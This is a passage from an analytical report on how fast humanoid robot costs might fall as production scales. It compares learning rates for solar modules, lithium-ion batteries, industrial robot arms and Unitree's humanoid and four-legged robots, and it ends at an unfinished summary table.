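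The number of humanoids is rising about as fast as such a test could require. Makers shipped as many in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. But most buyers are not using them as workers. Counterpoint Research counted only about 4,000 shipped to manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026, equal to around 1% of the industrial robots that factories install in six months. About 19% of shipments went to service and guidance work, such as in shops and at reception desks. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public places, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

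The mix of uses does seem to be shifting towards work. IDC estimated that more than 85% of 2025 shipments went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, well above Counterpoint's share for roughly similar uses in early 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites Smart Analytics Global's estimate that the share going to industrial and commercial uses rose by about 20 percentage points in a year. Some factory orders may also reflect policy, as China's industry ministry and state assets regulator want the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots in real workplaces by the end of 2026.

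An earlier forecast from Counterpoint Research provides a clearer test of Lee's case. The firm expected total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car-making taking 72% of that year's robots. Installations are already more than halfway to that total, but the share going to that kind of work would have to rise about fourfold. If it did, and the buyers then ordered more robots, Lee's case would be much weaker. Operators' records of robots that ran for 10,000 hours with few repairs would weaken it further.

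Cotra said she would expect the robot path to take longer if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. Figure's home trials suggest that progress hasn't stalled so far.

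## How fast costs fell for solar panels and batteries

Todd's 20% learning rate for robots is about the same as solar power's. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the natural comparison because both went from niche to mass-market products within a few decades, and researchers have good records of their prices. Their history helps in judging how fast robots could get cheaper and how long factories can keep doubling their output.

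### Solar modules

A solar module is a finished panel before mounting and wiring. For modules sold worldwide between 1968 and 1998, the price per watt fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, according to *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002), which collected 42 such learning rates for energy-related products. It also lists estimates of 18% for the world from 1976 to 1992 and 21% for Europe from 1976 to 1996. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used 41 years of inflation-adjusted selling prices and got 23%. Our World in Data, a research site, gives 20.2%.

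Progress was less even than the steady long-run rate suggests. While the European market was young, prices fell only 16% per doubling. They then fell 47% per doubling during a shakeout, and 21% once the market had settled. Prices can move differently from costs, because a firm with few rivals can keep its price up while its costs fall, then have to cut it quickly when competitors arrive. Humanoid prices could follow the same pattern, since so many makers are competing, so a few years of steep price cuts would be weak evidence about the underlying cost.

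Professional forecasters badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, whereas the average projection implied a fall of less than a quarter.

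### Lithium-ion batteries

Estimates for batteries used to vary more. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) found that earlier estimates of the learning rate ranged from 14% to 30%. Simple extrapolations from the price data behind those studies gave dates between 2009 and 2027 for cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour.

One study gathered 25 price series for lithium-ion cells, converted them to 2018 dollars and combined the most reliable ones. It found that cell prices had fallen about 97% since the first commercial cells in 1991. The estimated learning rate still depended on how the study measured experience.

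| Product | Period | Measure of experience | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lithium-ion cells | 1992–2016 | Number of cells | 20.4% |
| All lithium-ion cells | 1992–2016 | Energy capacity | 18.9% |
| Cylindrical cells only | 1992–2016 | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |

The choice of years had a larger effect on the estimated learning rate. When Ziegler and Trancik recalculated the rate for every interval of seven years or longer between 1991 and 2016, the results covered nearly the whole range of earlier estimates. Humanoid makers have only a few years of sales data, so any learning rate for humanoids is highly sensitive to the years chosen.

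Price per kilowatt-hour also leaves out some of the improvement, because cells of the same capacity became much smaller. When the two researchers counted energy density as part of what a buyer gets, the learning rate rose to 27% for all cells and 31% for cylindrical ones. Price alone would likewise leave out the improvement in a robot that got better hands but cost the same.

### Battery prices since 2010

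The research firm BloombergNEF surveys the price of complete battery packs, which include the casing and electronics around the cells. In 2025 dollars, the average price fell from about $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). That is a 93% drop, or about 16% a year.

At a learning rate of 18.9%, a 93% fall would take about 12.5 doublings of cumulative production, or one every 14 months for 15 years. Battery output seems to have grown more slowly, so pack prices probably fell faster than the long-run rate for cells would predict. Competition explains part of this. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's drop to factory overcapacity, intense competition and a switch to cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. McKerracher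 (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, argues that the fall came from more efficient manufacturing as well as thinner profit margins.

Battery pack prices rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kWh. This was only the second increase since BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010, and the company had expected another fall. Packs for stationary storage, such as grid batteries, rose 23% after falling 45% in 2025, while packs for electric cars rose only 2%, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The causes included strong demand for storage, more expensive materials, Chinese tax changes and American tariffs.

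In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, Evelina Stoikou, BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research, says that prices drop very steeply in young industries, while mature ones are more exposed to policy and to swings in supply and demand. She still expects battery prices to fall over five or ten years, but more gradually.

### How fast output grew

Solar and battery makers have kept output doubling for decades, but they have not sustained the pace that the fast robot scenarios need.

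| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar module production, over 41 years of data | 37% | 26 months | 31 years |
| Electricity from solar panels, over 30 years | 44% | 23 months | 27 years |
| Lithium-ion battery sales by capacity, since 1992 | 54% | 19 months | 22 years |
| Battery demand in 2025 | 35% | 28 months | 32 years |

The first row uses the average growth rate from Lafond and colleagues, and the second comes from Way and colleagues. The third follows from Ziegler and Trancik's finding that the annual market grew roughly 50,000-fold over about 25 years. The last comes from the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, which reports that demand grew by over 35% and passed 1.5 terawatt-hours (1.5 billion kilowatt-hours). The solar electricity figure reflects all working panels, not annual panel production.

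The battery industry went through nearly sixteen doublings in the quarter century after 1992, more than the fourteen that humanoid makers need to reach a billion robots a year. But Todd's five-year case requires a doubling about every four months. Denain and Rivière think a doubling every 6 to 9 months is possible after a demand shock, which would still be two to three times as fast as the battery industry's average.

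Ziegler and Trancik's figures imply that the early battery market grew nearly twentyfold from 1991 to 1992. Growth slowed after 1996. This slowdown supports Denain and Rivière's doubts about extrapolating from the first few thousand humanoids.

The records for solar panels and batteries are better evidence of how production responds to demand than of the limits of factories. Solar power was too expensive for most buyers for most of its history, so demand had to wait for costs to fall. A robot that could replace a worker would pay for itself even at a high price, so demand for it would not have to wait in the same way. Battery makers have also made cells faster than customers installed them. China made an estimated 557 gigawatt-hours of storage cells in 2025, more than double what the whole world installed, according to McKerracher.

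That glut did not last. Joule Post describes Chinese storage demand exceeding expectations and tightening the supply of LFP batteries. Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*, reports BloombergNEF's forecast of 45% growth in deployments that year, a rate that doubles them about every 22 months. If that was enough to use up the spare supply, an industry trying to double every six months would run short of something much sooner.

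The robots' batteries are unlikely to run short. Tesla's Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts and most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, which implies a battery of 0.6 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours. At the 2026 average price that costs $70 to $140, though small specialised packs would cost more. A billion such robots would need 0.6 to 1.2 terawatt-hours of batteries, or 40% to 80% of world demand in 2025. On these figures, the suggestion Todd repeated that a billion robots a year would take ten times current lithium production is far too high. It would imply a battery of about 15 kilowatt-hours in each robot, enough to run it for about fifty hours.

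### Which products get cheaper quickly

Solar modules and batteries are unusual in how steadily their costs have fallen. Way and colleagues divide technologies into a small group whose costs fall steadily and a much larger group whose costs, after inflation, have stayed about the same. Oil, coal and gas cost roughly what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Using solar power as the model for robot costs assumes that robots belong to the small group.

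Even among products that did improve, McDonald and Schrattenholzer's collection runs from almost nothing to 30% or more:

| Product | Period | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower plants, rich countries | 1975–1993 | 1.4% |
| Nuclear power plants, rich countries | 1975–1993 | 5.8% |
| Coal power plants, rich countries | 1975–1993 | 7.6% |
| Air conditioners, Japan | 1972–1997 | 10% |
| Ford Model T | 1909–1918 | 14% |
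| Compact fluorescent lamps, United States | 1992–1998 | 16% |
| Solar modules, world | 1968–1998 | 20% |
| Sony laser diodes | 1982–1994 | 23% |
| Pocket calculators, United States | Early 1970s | 30% |

Computer hardware had even higher learning rates. The exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimated imply rates of about 38% for memory chips, 44% for transistors and 47% for hard disks.

The products with the lowest learning rates are mostly huge and built one at a time on site, often to different designs. Those with the highest rates are small, identical and made by the million in factories. It makes sense that the second kind improves faster, because engineers at a factory that makes a million units a year can constantly try changes and see the results, while dam engineers get one chance in several years. The pattern has exceptions, such as Japanese air conditioners, which were mass-produced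 but had a learning rate of only 10%.

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, which uses earlier data from Nagy and colleagues, shows a similar spread. Hardware industries had to double production one to two and a half times to halve the cost, a learning rate of 24% to 50%. A group of mostly electrical products needed two to five doublings, a learning rate of 13% to 29%.

General-purpose robots would be mass-produced in identical copies, like the products whose costs fell fast. But chip makers cut the cost of a transistor largely by making it smaller, and a robot that has to lift boxes or reach shelves can't shrink much. It also has dozens of moving joints that need precise assembly and eventually wear out. The Model T and the air conditioner, which are also made of metal parts and motors, are probably closer comparisons than the solar panel. On that basis, Todd's 20% is plausible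 but a little optimistic, and 10% to 15% is a reasonable guess for the mechanical parts.

### How well experience curves forecast

An experience curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Several researchers have therefore tested it by fitting it to the data available at some past date, forecasting the years that followed, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

Nagy and colleagues compared experience curves, or Wright's law, with several other formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was "not far behind", according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Lafond and colleagues tested 51 products, using only six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though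 they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

They also worked out how large the errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

V = 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

σ measures how much cost jumps around the curve from year to year, and 1.37 allows for the fact that one year's jump tends to carry over into the next. The first term in the bracket, τ, comes from future jumps. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated slope and is the larger of the two when the record is short.

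For solar modules, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. Ten years ahead, V is about 0.36, so the standard error, its square root, is 0.60. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the central forecast is that modules will cost 30% of their starting price after ten years. Even with four decades of data on one of the most regular experience curves known, the 95% range is roughly tenfold, from 9% to 97% of the starting price.

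A product with only six years of data and the same year-to-year noise would have a forecast range from about 5% to 180% of the starting price, so the forecast could not rule out an increase. The formula also assumes that production keeps growing at the old rate. If production grows twice as fast, the second term roughly quadruples, which would make robot costs harder to forecast after a demand shock.

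Way and colleagues report that across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the actual errors matched the predicted ones at every horizon up to 20 years. However, these tests share much of their data, and Lafond and colleagues warn that the data are probably biased. They drew the data from published experience curves, and people seldom publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper.

### A $50,000 robot at three learning rates

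Suppose a capable robot costs $50,000 today and makers have built 54,000 of them, about as many humanoids as Counterpoint counted for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. After ten doublings, cumulative production would reach about 55 million.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings | Robots built before the cost reaches $10,000 | Total spending above $10,000 a robot until then |
|---|---|---|---|
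| 10% | $17,400 | 2.1 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| 20% | $5,400 | 8 million | $35 billion |
| 30% | $1,400 | 1.2 million | $8 billion |

The lowest and highest learning rates give costs that differ twelvefold, and they change even more how many robots companies have to build before the price falls to a given level. McDonald and Schrattenholzer showed the same effect for a power technology that had to halve its cost to compete. Lowering the learning rate from 20% to 10% raised the capacity that had to be built first from 9 to 96 gigawatts, and the extra spending from $2 billion to $16 billion.

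The extra cost in the last column matters only if robots are not yet worth their price. At a 10% learning rate, the robots would cost $3.8 trillion more than they would at $10,000 each, and no investor would pay that to subsidise machines that lose money. But if a $50,000 robot does work worth several times its price before it wears out, buyers would willingly pay the extra.

The learning rate therefore matters more if robots wear out quickly. A $17,400 robot that works around the clock for three years costs $0.66 an hour, so far below a worker's wage that a lower price would hardly change demand. If it lasts one year on single shifts, it costs $6 an hour before repairs, compared with $0.49 for the $1,400 robot. A low learning rate would cause little delay under Todd's assumptions, but under Lee's it could confine robots to a niche market.

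### Whether making more lowers the cost

An experience curve shows that cost and cumulative production move together, but the cause could run either way. Manufacturers may learn to cut costs by producing more, or lower costs may increase sales. The two could also be unrelated, because if production grows steadily for one reason and cost falls steadily for another, plotting them still gives a perfect experience curve. Its exponent b is the yearly fall in log cost divided by the yearly growth in log cumulative production. For solar modules this is 0.121 / 0.318, or 0.38, the same exponent that Lafond and colleagues measured.

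Learning rates can be misleading when production grows slowly. In the data, milk has a learning rate of 83%, higher than that of any computer part, although dairy farming improved by only about 2% a year. Cumulative milk production grew less than 1% a year and would take about a century to double, so the formula attributes a century of ordinary progress to a single doubling.

Lafond and colleagues say that the correlation between experience and falling costs is well established, but the causal link is not. Some of the research they review found that costs in certain fields fell steadily even when experience did not grow exponentially. Other work suggests that experience matters indirectly, because firms that expect to sell more spend more on research. Way and colleagues similarly treat cumulative production as a convenient stand-in for effort and research spending.

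To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which production rose for some reason other than falling cost, such as a government ordering aircraft for a war. Production of most peacetime goods grows too smoothly to help. As a result, Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well, so their good record doesn't show which is right.

Future robot costs depend heavily on whether production experience or the passage of time caused solar's price falls, because the fast scenarios fit decades of production growth into a few years. Reaching a billion robots a year in five years would take about 13 doublings of cumulative production. A robot that starts at $50,000 and follows solar's price history would cost about $1,600 after five years if experience caused all of solar's price falls, about $27,000 if the passage of time caused all of them, and about $6,700 if the two contributed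 equally.

The calendar-only figure is almost certainly too high, because a rush to build robots would bring far more engineers and money, and AI might do much of the research. But some improvements take time whatever the budget, such as finding out which gears fail after two years. The $1,600 figure is right only if robot makers learn as much from five years of rapid production as solar firms learned from decades, so a figure nearer the middle seems a better guess. If so, most early buyers in a fast scale-up would pay much more than a simple experience curve predicts.

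### Material costs

Learning makes factories more efficient but has little effect on the price of copper or steel. Way and colleagues note that mineral prices have stayed roughly constant for over a century. A simple way to account for this is to hold material prices constant and apply the experience curve to the rest of a product's cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that $3,000 of the $50,000 robot is raw materials whose cost does not fall. After ten doublings at a 20% learning rate, the robot would cost about $8,000 instead of $5,400. At 30% it would cost about $4,300 instead of $1,400, and at 10% about $19,400 instead of $17,400. Material costs therefore raise the optimistic forecasts the most, and they narrow the gap between the highest and lowest costs from twelvefold to less than fivefold.

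Way and colleagues reject cost floors. They know of no evidence for them, and solar costs repeatedly fell below the minimums that energy modellers set. Their objection is a good one against any particular number, because engineers can change the materials. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery packs cost an average of $81 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against $128 for packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt, according to BloombergNEF. A floor based on today's materials is therefore likely to be too high. A robot still can't cost less than the cheapest metal and plastic that will do the job, and that minimum limits cost cuts sooner for an 80 kg machine than for a computer chip.

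Rapid growth can also make materials more expensive. Battery prices rose in 2022 when raw material costs spiked. Lithium and cobalt prices rose again in 2025, but LFP batteries and long-term contracts protected buyers, and pack prices still fell. McKerracher warned that high metal prices would eventually affect pack prices if they lasted. *Rising lithium battery material prices trigger widespread inflation* (Huang, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the prices of battery materials had been rising for a year, and pack prices followed.

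According to the IEA, investment in critical minerals fell 9% in 2025, and lithium specialists cut theirs by around 40% after a period of oversupply and low prices. They did so even though lithium demand had been growing about 25% a year. If robot makers tried to double output every few months, they would put their suppliers under much greater strain, and prices would probably rise well before new mines and refineries could open.

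## How fast costs have fallen for industrial robots and humanoids

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable record of robot costs, so they used learning rates from other industries. Several partial records do exist, including price data for industrial robot arms going back to the 1980s. The Chinese company Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, also disclosed its sales, prices and production costs when it listed its shares in 2026. Learning rates calculated from these records range from under 10% to about 50%, depending largely on what the data measure and how fast production was growing at the time.

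### ARK's 50% and what happened by 2025

The most quoted learning rate for industrial robots, roughly 50%, comes from the investment firm ARK (Korus 2017, *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*). ARK forecast that by 2025 a robot would cost less than $11,000 and makers would sell 3.4 million a year, up from about 380,000 in 2017. The consultancy BCG expected a price of about $24,000 because it thought material costs would stop the decline. Korus answered that 3D printing could cut the material in a robot by up to 75%.

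Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, less than a fifth of ARK's forecast. Sales grew about 6% a year from 2017, but would have had to grow 31% a year to meet the forecast.

Dividing the market value of industrial robot installations by the number of robots installed gives an average price. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the worldwide market value at a record $16.7 billion in January 2026. IFR did not name the year this covered, but its newest annual statistics at the time were for 2024. It later reported the 2025 total and an 11% rise from the year before, which together imply about 541,000 installations worldwide in 2024. The average robot therefore cost about $31,000, nearly three times ARK's figure. If the $16.7 billion was for 2025 instead, the average would be about $28,000.

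BCG came much closer. American consumer prices rose by a little over 25% between 2017 and 2024, so $31,000 in 2024 is about $24,000 in 2017 dollars.

The same numbers give a rough check on the learning rate. Since $16.7 billion was a record, the 380,000 robots sold in 2017 can't have brought in more than that, or about $44,000 each. The average price therefore fell by at most 30% by 2024, or 45% after inflation. Makers installed roughly 3.3 million robots in those seven years, probably about as many as in the industry's whole earlier history, so cumulative production about doubled. This implies a learning rate of at most about 45% after inflation, so ARK's 50% was high but not absurd as a description of the average price, although the average price is a flawed measure.

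### What the average price leaves out

The average price is the value of all robots sold divided by their number, so a desktop arm counts the same as one that lifts car bodies. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) collects these averages from three decades of IFR reports. The table gives some of them in thousands of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Market | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 |
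|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112 | 79 | 62 | 53 |
| Germany | 99 | 49 | 58 | 50 |
| South Korea | no data | 28 | 22 | 22 |
| China | no data | no data | 45 | 32 |

Prices in North America and Germany halved in 29 years, but not steadily. The German average fell to $47,000 in 2001, rose to $85,000 in 2009 and then fell again. Exchange rates explain much of this variation, because about 90% of robot makers were European or Japanese and the table is in dollars. In Italy the average rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008.

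Korus wrote that robot prices had dropped by roughly half in a decade. Between 2007 and 2017, the average price fell 44% in China, 13% in North America and 9% in South Korea, but rose 23% in Germany. A worldwide average can fall much faster than prices in most countries if a growing share of robots goes to a market that buys cheap ones, and China's share of sales was growing quickly. IFR also attributes part of the decline to buyers choosing smaller robots, which, like the shift toward China, doesn't make a given robot cheaper to build.

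ARK's starting point was also low. A 50 to 60% fall to $11,000 must have started at $22,000 to $27,500, which is below the 2017 average in every country for which Jurkat and colleagues have data.

### Prices adjusted for quality

Average prices can also understate progress, because a robot bought in 2005 was faster and more accurate than one bought in 1990. Until 2005, IFR tried to correct for this. Five multinational makers each reported list prices for two models, along with their payload, reach, speed and accuracy. IFR then estimated what a robot with 2005 abilities would have cost in earlier years.

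Uncorrected prices fell 40 to 60% between 1990 and 2005, depending on the country, while corrected prices fell more than 75%. If cumulative production rose three- or fourfold in that time, the corrected index gives a learning rate of 50% or more, so these data can easily produce a figure like ARK's.

The correction was generous, however. IFR assumed that the cost of a robot's moving parts rises in proportion to their performance, so it treated a gain in accuracy as a proportional gain in quality. It gave the controller a fifth of the total weight and priced it with the US price index for computers, which was falling very fast in the 1990s. Cheaper computing would also lower the cost of a humanoid somewhat, but not the cost of its motors and gears.

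Quality has also been improving more slowly. *Measuring Robot Quality*, a discussion paper from the economics research network CEPR, compares two Japanese price series from 1990 to 2018: the prices buyers paid, and the Bank of Japan's index, which removes the effect of better quality. Dividing the first by the second gives a measure of quality, and its annual growth was about three percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. If experience were driving quality, it should have improved quickly in the 2010s, when Chinese demand was pushing up world production.

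*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses Japanese shipment records from 1978 to 2017 that list robots by task. Welding robots became much cheaper over that period, while the prices of assembly robots fell less. Much of the work people hope to give general-purpose robots is closer to assembly than to welding, which is a mild reason to expect their costs to fall more slowly than the industry average.

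### When robot production was growing fast

The long record is also a weak guide to a rapid scale-up because production grew slowly. Cumulative production probably rose six- to tenfold between 1990 and 2019, or about three doublings in 29 years. Over that period, the average price in North America fell by three quarters after inflation, or only about 5% a year. That gives a learning rate of 35 to 42%, but as with milk, the rate includes about a decade of general progress for each doubling.

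Japan in the early 1980s is a better comparison, because its robot makers were expanding quickly. Ayres and Funk proposed using experience curves to predict how factories would adopt robots and other automated equipment. In *The Economic Benefits of Computer-Integrated Manufacturing (Paper I)* (1987), they gave the usual range of learning rates for other industries but did not measure one for robots. Tani measured a learning rate for robots in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (1987), for a forecasting model that built on Ayres and Funk's.

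Tani studied the more capable types of robot, which could repeat a recorded movement, follow numerical instructions or respond to sensors. Between 1980 and 1985, Japan's cumulative production of these robots rose from 3,300 to 84,800, more than four and a half doublings, while their average price fell from 12.6 million yen to 7.7 million. The fitted curve matched the data closely and gave a learning rate of 9.6%.

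The sample has only six yearly prices, and Tani left out robots made before 1980 because their prices were unstable and lower than the later ones. Including those prices would have made the decline look smaller, but counting the early robots as experience would have raised the learning rate by reducing the number of doublings. Still, this is the only period in the industrial robot record when growth was anything like what the fast scenarios assume. Cumulative production doubled about every 13 months, and the learning rate was about a fifth of ARK's.

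### Whether cheaper robots create their own demand

ARK forecast a ninefold rise in sales because it expected falling prices to bring in many more buyers. Adachi and colleagues found that in Japan, a 1% cut in the price of robots raised their use by 1.54%. If worldwide sales had responded the same way, a price cut of 50 to 60% would have multiplied them by about three or four, so ARK's sales forecast would have been far too high even if its price forecast had been right.

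The response to price also determines whether cost cuts alone can keep an industry growing. Suppose cost falls along an experience curve with exponent b, buyers respond to price with elasticity e, and nothing else changes. Annual sales are then proportional to

Q^(e × b)

where Q is cumulative production. If e × b is above 1, sales grow faster than Q and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer. With Japan's elasticity of 1.54, the exponent b has to be above 0.65, which is a learning rate of 36%. At ARK's 50%, growth would accelerate by itself. At 20%, each doubling of cumulative production would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and at 10% about 1.7 times as long.

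Ayres and Funk found the same threshold from the producer's side. They calculated that a firm with its own market niche earns growing profits from an experience curve only if the elasticity exceeds 1/b. They thought semiconductors could easily meet this condition and mature industries could not.

Industrial robots fit the slow case, because their prices fell for decades while sales rose only gradually. Humanoid sales would probably also rise gradually if the robots got cheaper without getting more useful, so the fast scenarios depend on a jump in what robots can do. If a robot could suddenly do most manual work, demand would be far higher at any price, and the Japanese elasticity would be a poor guide to sales.

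### The arm is less than half the cost

IFR's market values cover only the robot. A working installation also needs computers, software and other equipment, and Jurkat and colleagues report IFR's estimate that the robot makes up only about a third of the total cost. Tani used a survey by Japan's robot industry association, which put the whole system at 2.07 times the price of the robot. On those ratios, an installation using today's average $31,000 arm costs $64,000 to $93,000.

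Cheaper arms therefore save buyers less than the fall in arm prices suggests. If the arm halved in price and everything else stayed the same, the installation would cost only 17 to 24% less. Other costs may also fall more slowly, because engineers design much of the rest of the installation for a particular factory.

General-purpose robots could have their biggest cost advantage in installation. Korus expected robots with better sensing and machine learning to need little or no programming and to work outside safety cages. A $50,000 humanoid that could start work after watching someone do the job might cost less overall than a $31,000 arm that needs months of engineering. But if the humanoid still needs a fence, special fixtures and a visiting engineer, its total cost could be two or three times its purchase price. Todd's estimate of the hourly cost left out installation.

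### How Unitree's humanoid price fell

Humanoids have a much shorter history than industrial robots. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports a widely cited drop in Unitree's average humanoid price, from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, while the company's profit margins improved.

The prospectus for Unitree's stock-market listing (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026) gives yearly sales, revenue and production cost for humanoids. The figures below come from dividing these numbers. One dollar is worth about seven yuan.

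| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Production cost per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |

The price did fall, and eWeek's 2025 figure of 167,600 yuan is only slightly different. Unitree's overall margin rose to 60%, but its margin on humanoids fell by 24 percentage points.

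China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives the same three-year total of 5,632 humanoids sold. It also reports more than 5,500 shipments in 2025. Shipments differ from sales, perhaps because some robots had left the factory before the company booked the sale, but the difference is too small to affect the learning rate.

Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales went from 5 to 5,632, or about ten doublings, while the price fell 72%, a learning rate of 12%. The first five robots are a poor guide to mass production, though, and Unitree warns that the 2023 figures are not comparable with later ones because humanoids were so scarce then. Starting from 2024 gives 3.8 doublings and a 36% price fall, a learning rate of 11%.

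Even the 11% figure overstates how much cheaper the robots became to make. The price fell by 427,000 yuan between 2023 and 2025, but only about 12,000 yuan of that came from lower production costs, and the rest was profit that Unitree gave up. The cost per robot did fall 23% between 2024 and 2025, which accounts for a fifth of that year's price cut and implies a learning rate of 7%.

### The shift to smaller robots

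Part of that 23% also comes from a shift to a smaller model, not from a saving on any particular robot. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is full-sized, but the medium-sized G1, launched in May 2024, soon became its main product. The G1 has a lower price and a lower production cost than the H1, according to 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, which reports on the company's online presentation to investors. The H1 sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* lists the G1 from 85,000 yuan and the newer R1 Air from 29,900.

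Unitree's accounts put all its humanoids in one category, so a shift in sales from the H1 to the cheaper G1 could explain the fall in their average price even if neither model got cheaper. If the H1 stayed at 593,400 yuan and the average G1, with optional extras, stayed at 150,000, sales of about 100 H1s and 310 G1s would produce the actual average for 2024, and about 190 H1s and 5,000 G1s would produce the 2025 average. Those are plausible sales figures.

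The shift probably explains most of the fall since 2023, but not all of it, because Unitree also cut prices in 2025, citing competition and lower costs. The shift may also explain much of the decline in production cost in 2025, the G1's first full year on sale.

The production cost rose in 2024, which is odd if cheaper G1s were replacing H1s. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 figure is unreliable because it averages only five robots.

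Prices could keep falling for a while even if production costs don't. Four Chinese competitors that Unitree compares itself with had an average gross margin of 44% in 2025. If Unitree's margin on humanoids fell to that level and its costs stayed the same, the average price would drop by another third, to about 110,000 yuan.

Revenue per robot at AgiBot, the largest maker, has hardly changed so far in 2026, even though its cumulative output nearly tripled in the first half of the year. Global Times reports that AgiBot's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026. Omdia counted over 5,000 shipments for 2025, and the company reported 9,700 for the first half of 2026, so revenue per robot was at most 210,000 yuan in 2025 and about 206,000 in the first half of 2026. These figures are an imperfect guide to prices, because some of the revenue will have come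 from services and other products, and AgiBot may have sold more of its larger robots.

### Four-legged robots

Unitree's four-legged robots are a more useful guide because the company has sold tens of thousands of them and its margins on them rose while prices fell. The 2022 row comes from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and the other rows come from the prospectus.

| Year | Four-legged robots sold | Average price (yuan) | Production cost per robot (yuan) |
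|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | not reported |
| 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 |
| 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 |

From 2023 to 2025, the cumulative total grew more than sixfold, the price fell 21% and the production cost fell 39%. The learning rate is therefore 8% on price and 17% on production cost. Including the robots Unitree sold before 2022 would raise both rates slightly, because the cumulative total would have doubled fewer times.

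Humanoid prices fell faster than costs because early buyers had paid a huge premium. Prices of four-legged robots fell more slowly than costs, and Unitree kept the difference. A forecaster who used prices alone would get similar learning rates for the two products, even though their prices had moved differently relative to costs.

The model mix also affects the average cost of four-legged robots. The Go2, a cheap consumer model, took a larger share of sales in 2024 and lowered the average, while industrial models later raised it. The 17% may therefore be a little high, but it is the best available measure of how fast a maker of legged robots has cut its costs.

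### What the parts cost

Materials, including bought-in parts, made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, up from 73% the year before, according to the company's accounts. Labour made up 8% and factory overheads 10%. This suggests that faster assembly can save little more, and that most further savings would have to come from cheaper motors, gears, sensors and electronics, whether Unitree makes or buys them.

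Bank of America's forecasts also imply a learning rate of about 10%. The bank expects the parts of a Chinese-built humanoid, which cost $35,000 in 2025, to cost less than half as much by 2030. Its shipment forecasts would take cumulative production from about 20,000 to about 2.4 million, which is nearly seven doublings.

Its $35,000 starting point is about four times the $8,800 that Unitree spent, on average, to make a humanoid in 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the robots. Unitree sells mainly medium-sized machines for research, education and entertainment, and it makes its own motors and joints. A full-sized robot with working hands needs many more actuators. The $35,000 figure is the better starting point for robots meant to replace workers.

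Yicai Global puts the price of comparable humanoids made outside China at $30,000 to over $130,000, against about $12,000 for the G1. These are selling prices, so they also reflect higher wages and smaller production runs, and some of the foreign robots are more capable. But materials make up most of a humanoid's cost, at least in Unitree's case, so much of the gap probably comes from parts. A Western maker that had to avoid Chinese suppliers would start with higher costs. It would also have less experience, since most production so far has been in China.

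### A learning rate for forecasts

Set side by side, the measurements line up with how fast production was growing.

| Product | Period | Cumulative production doubled every | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
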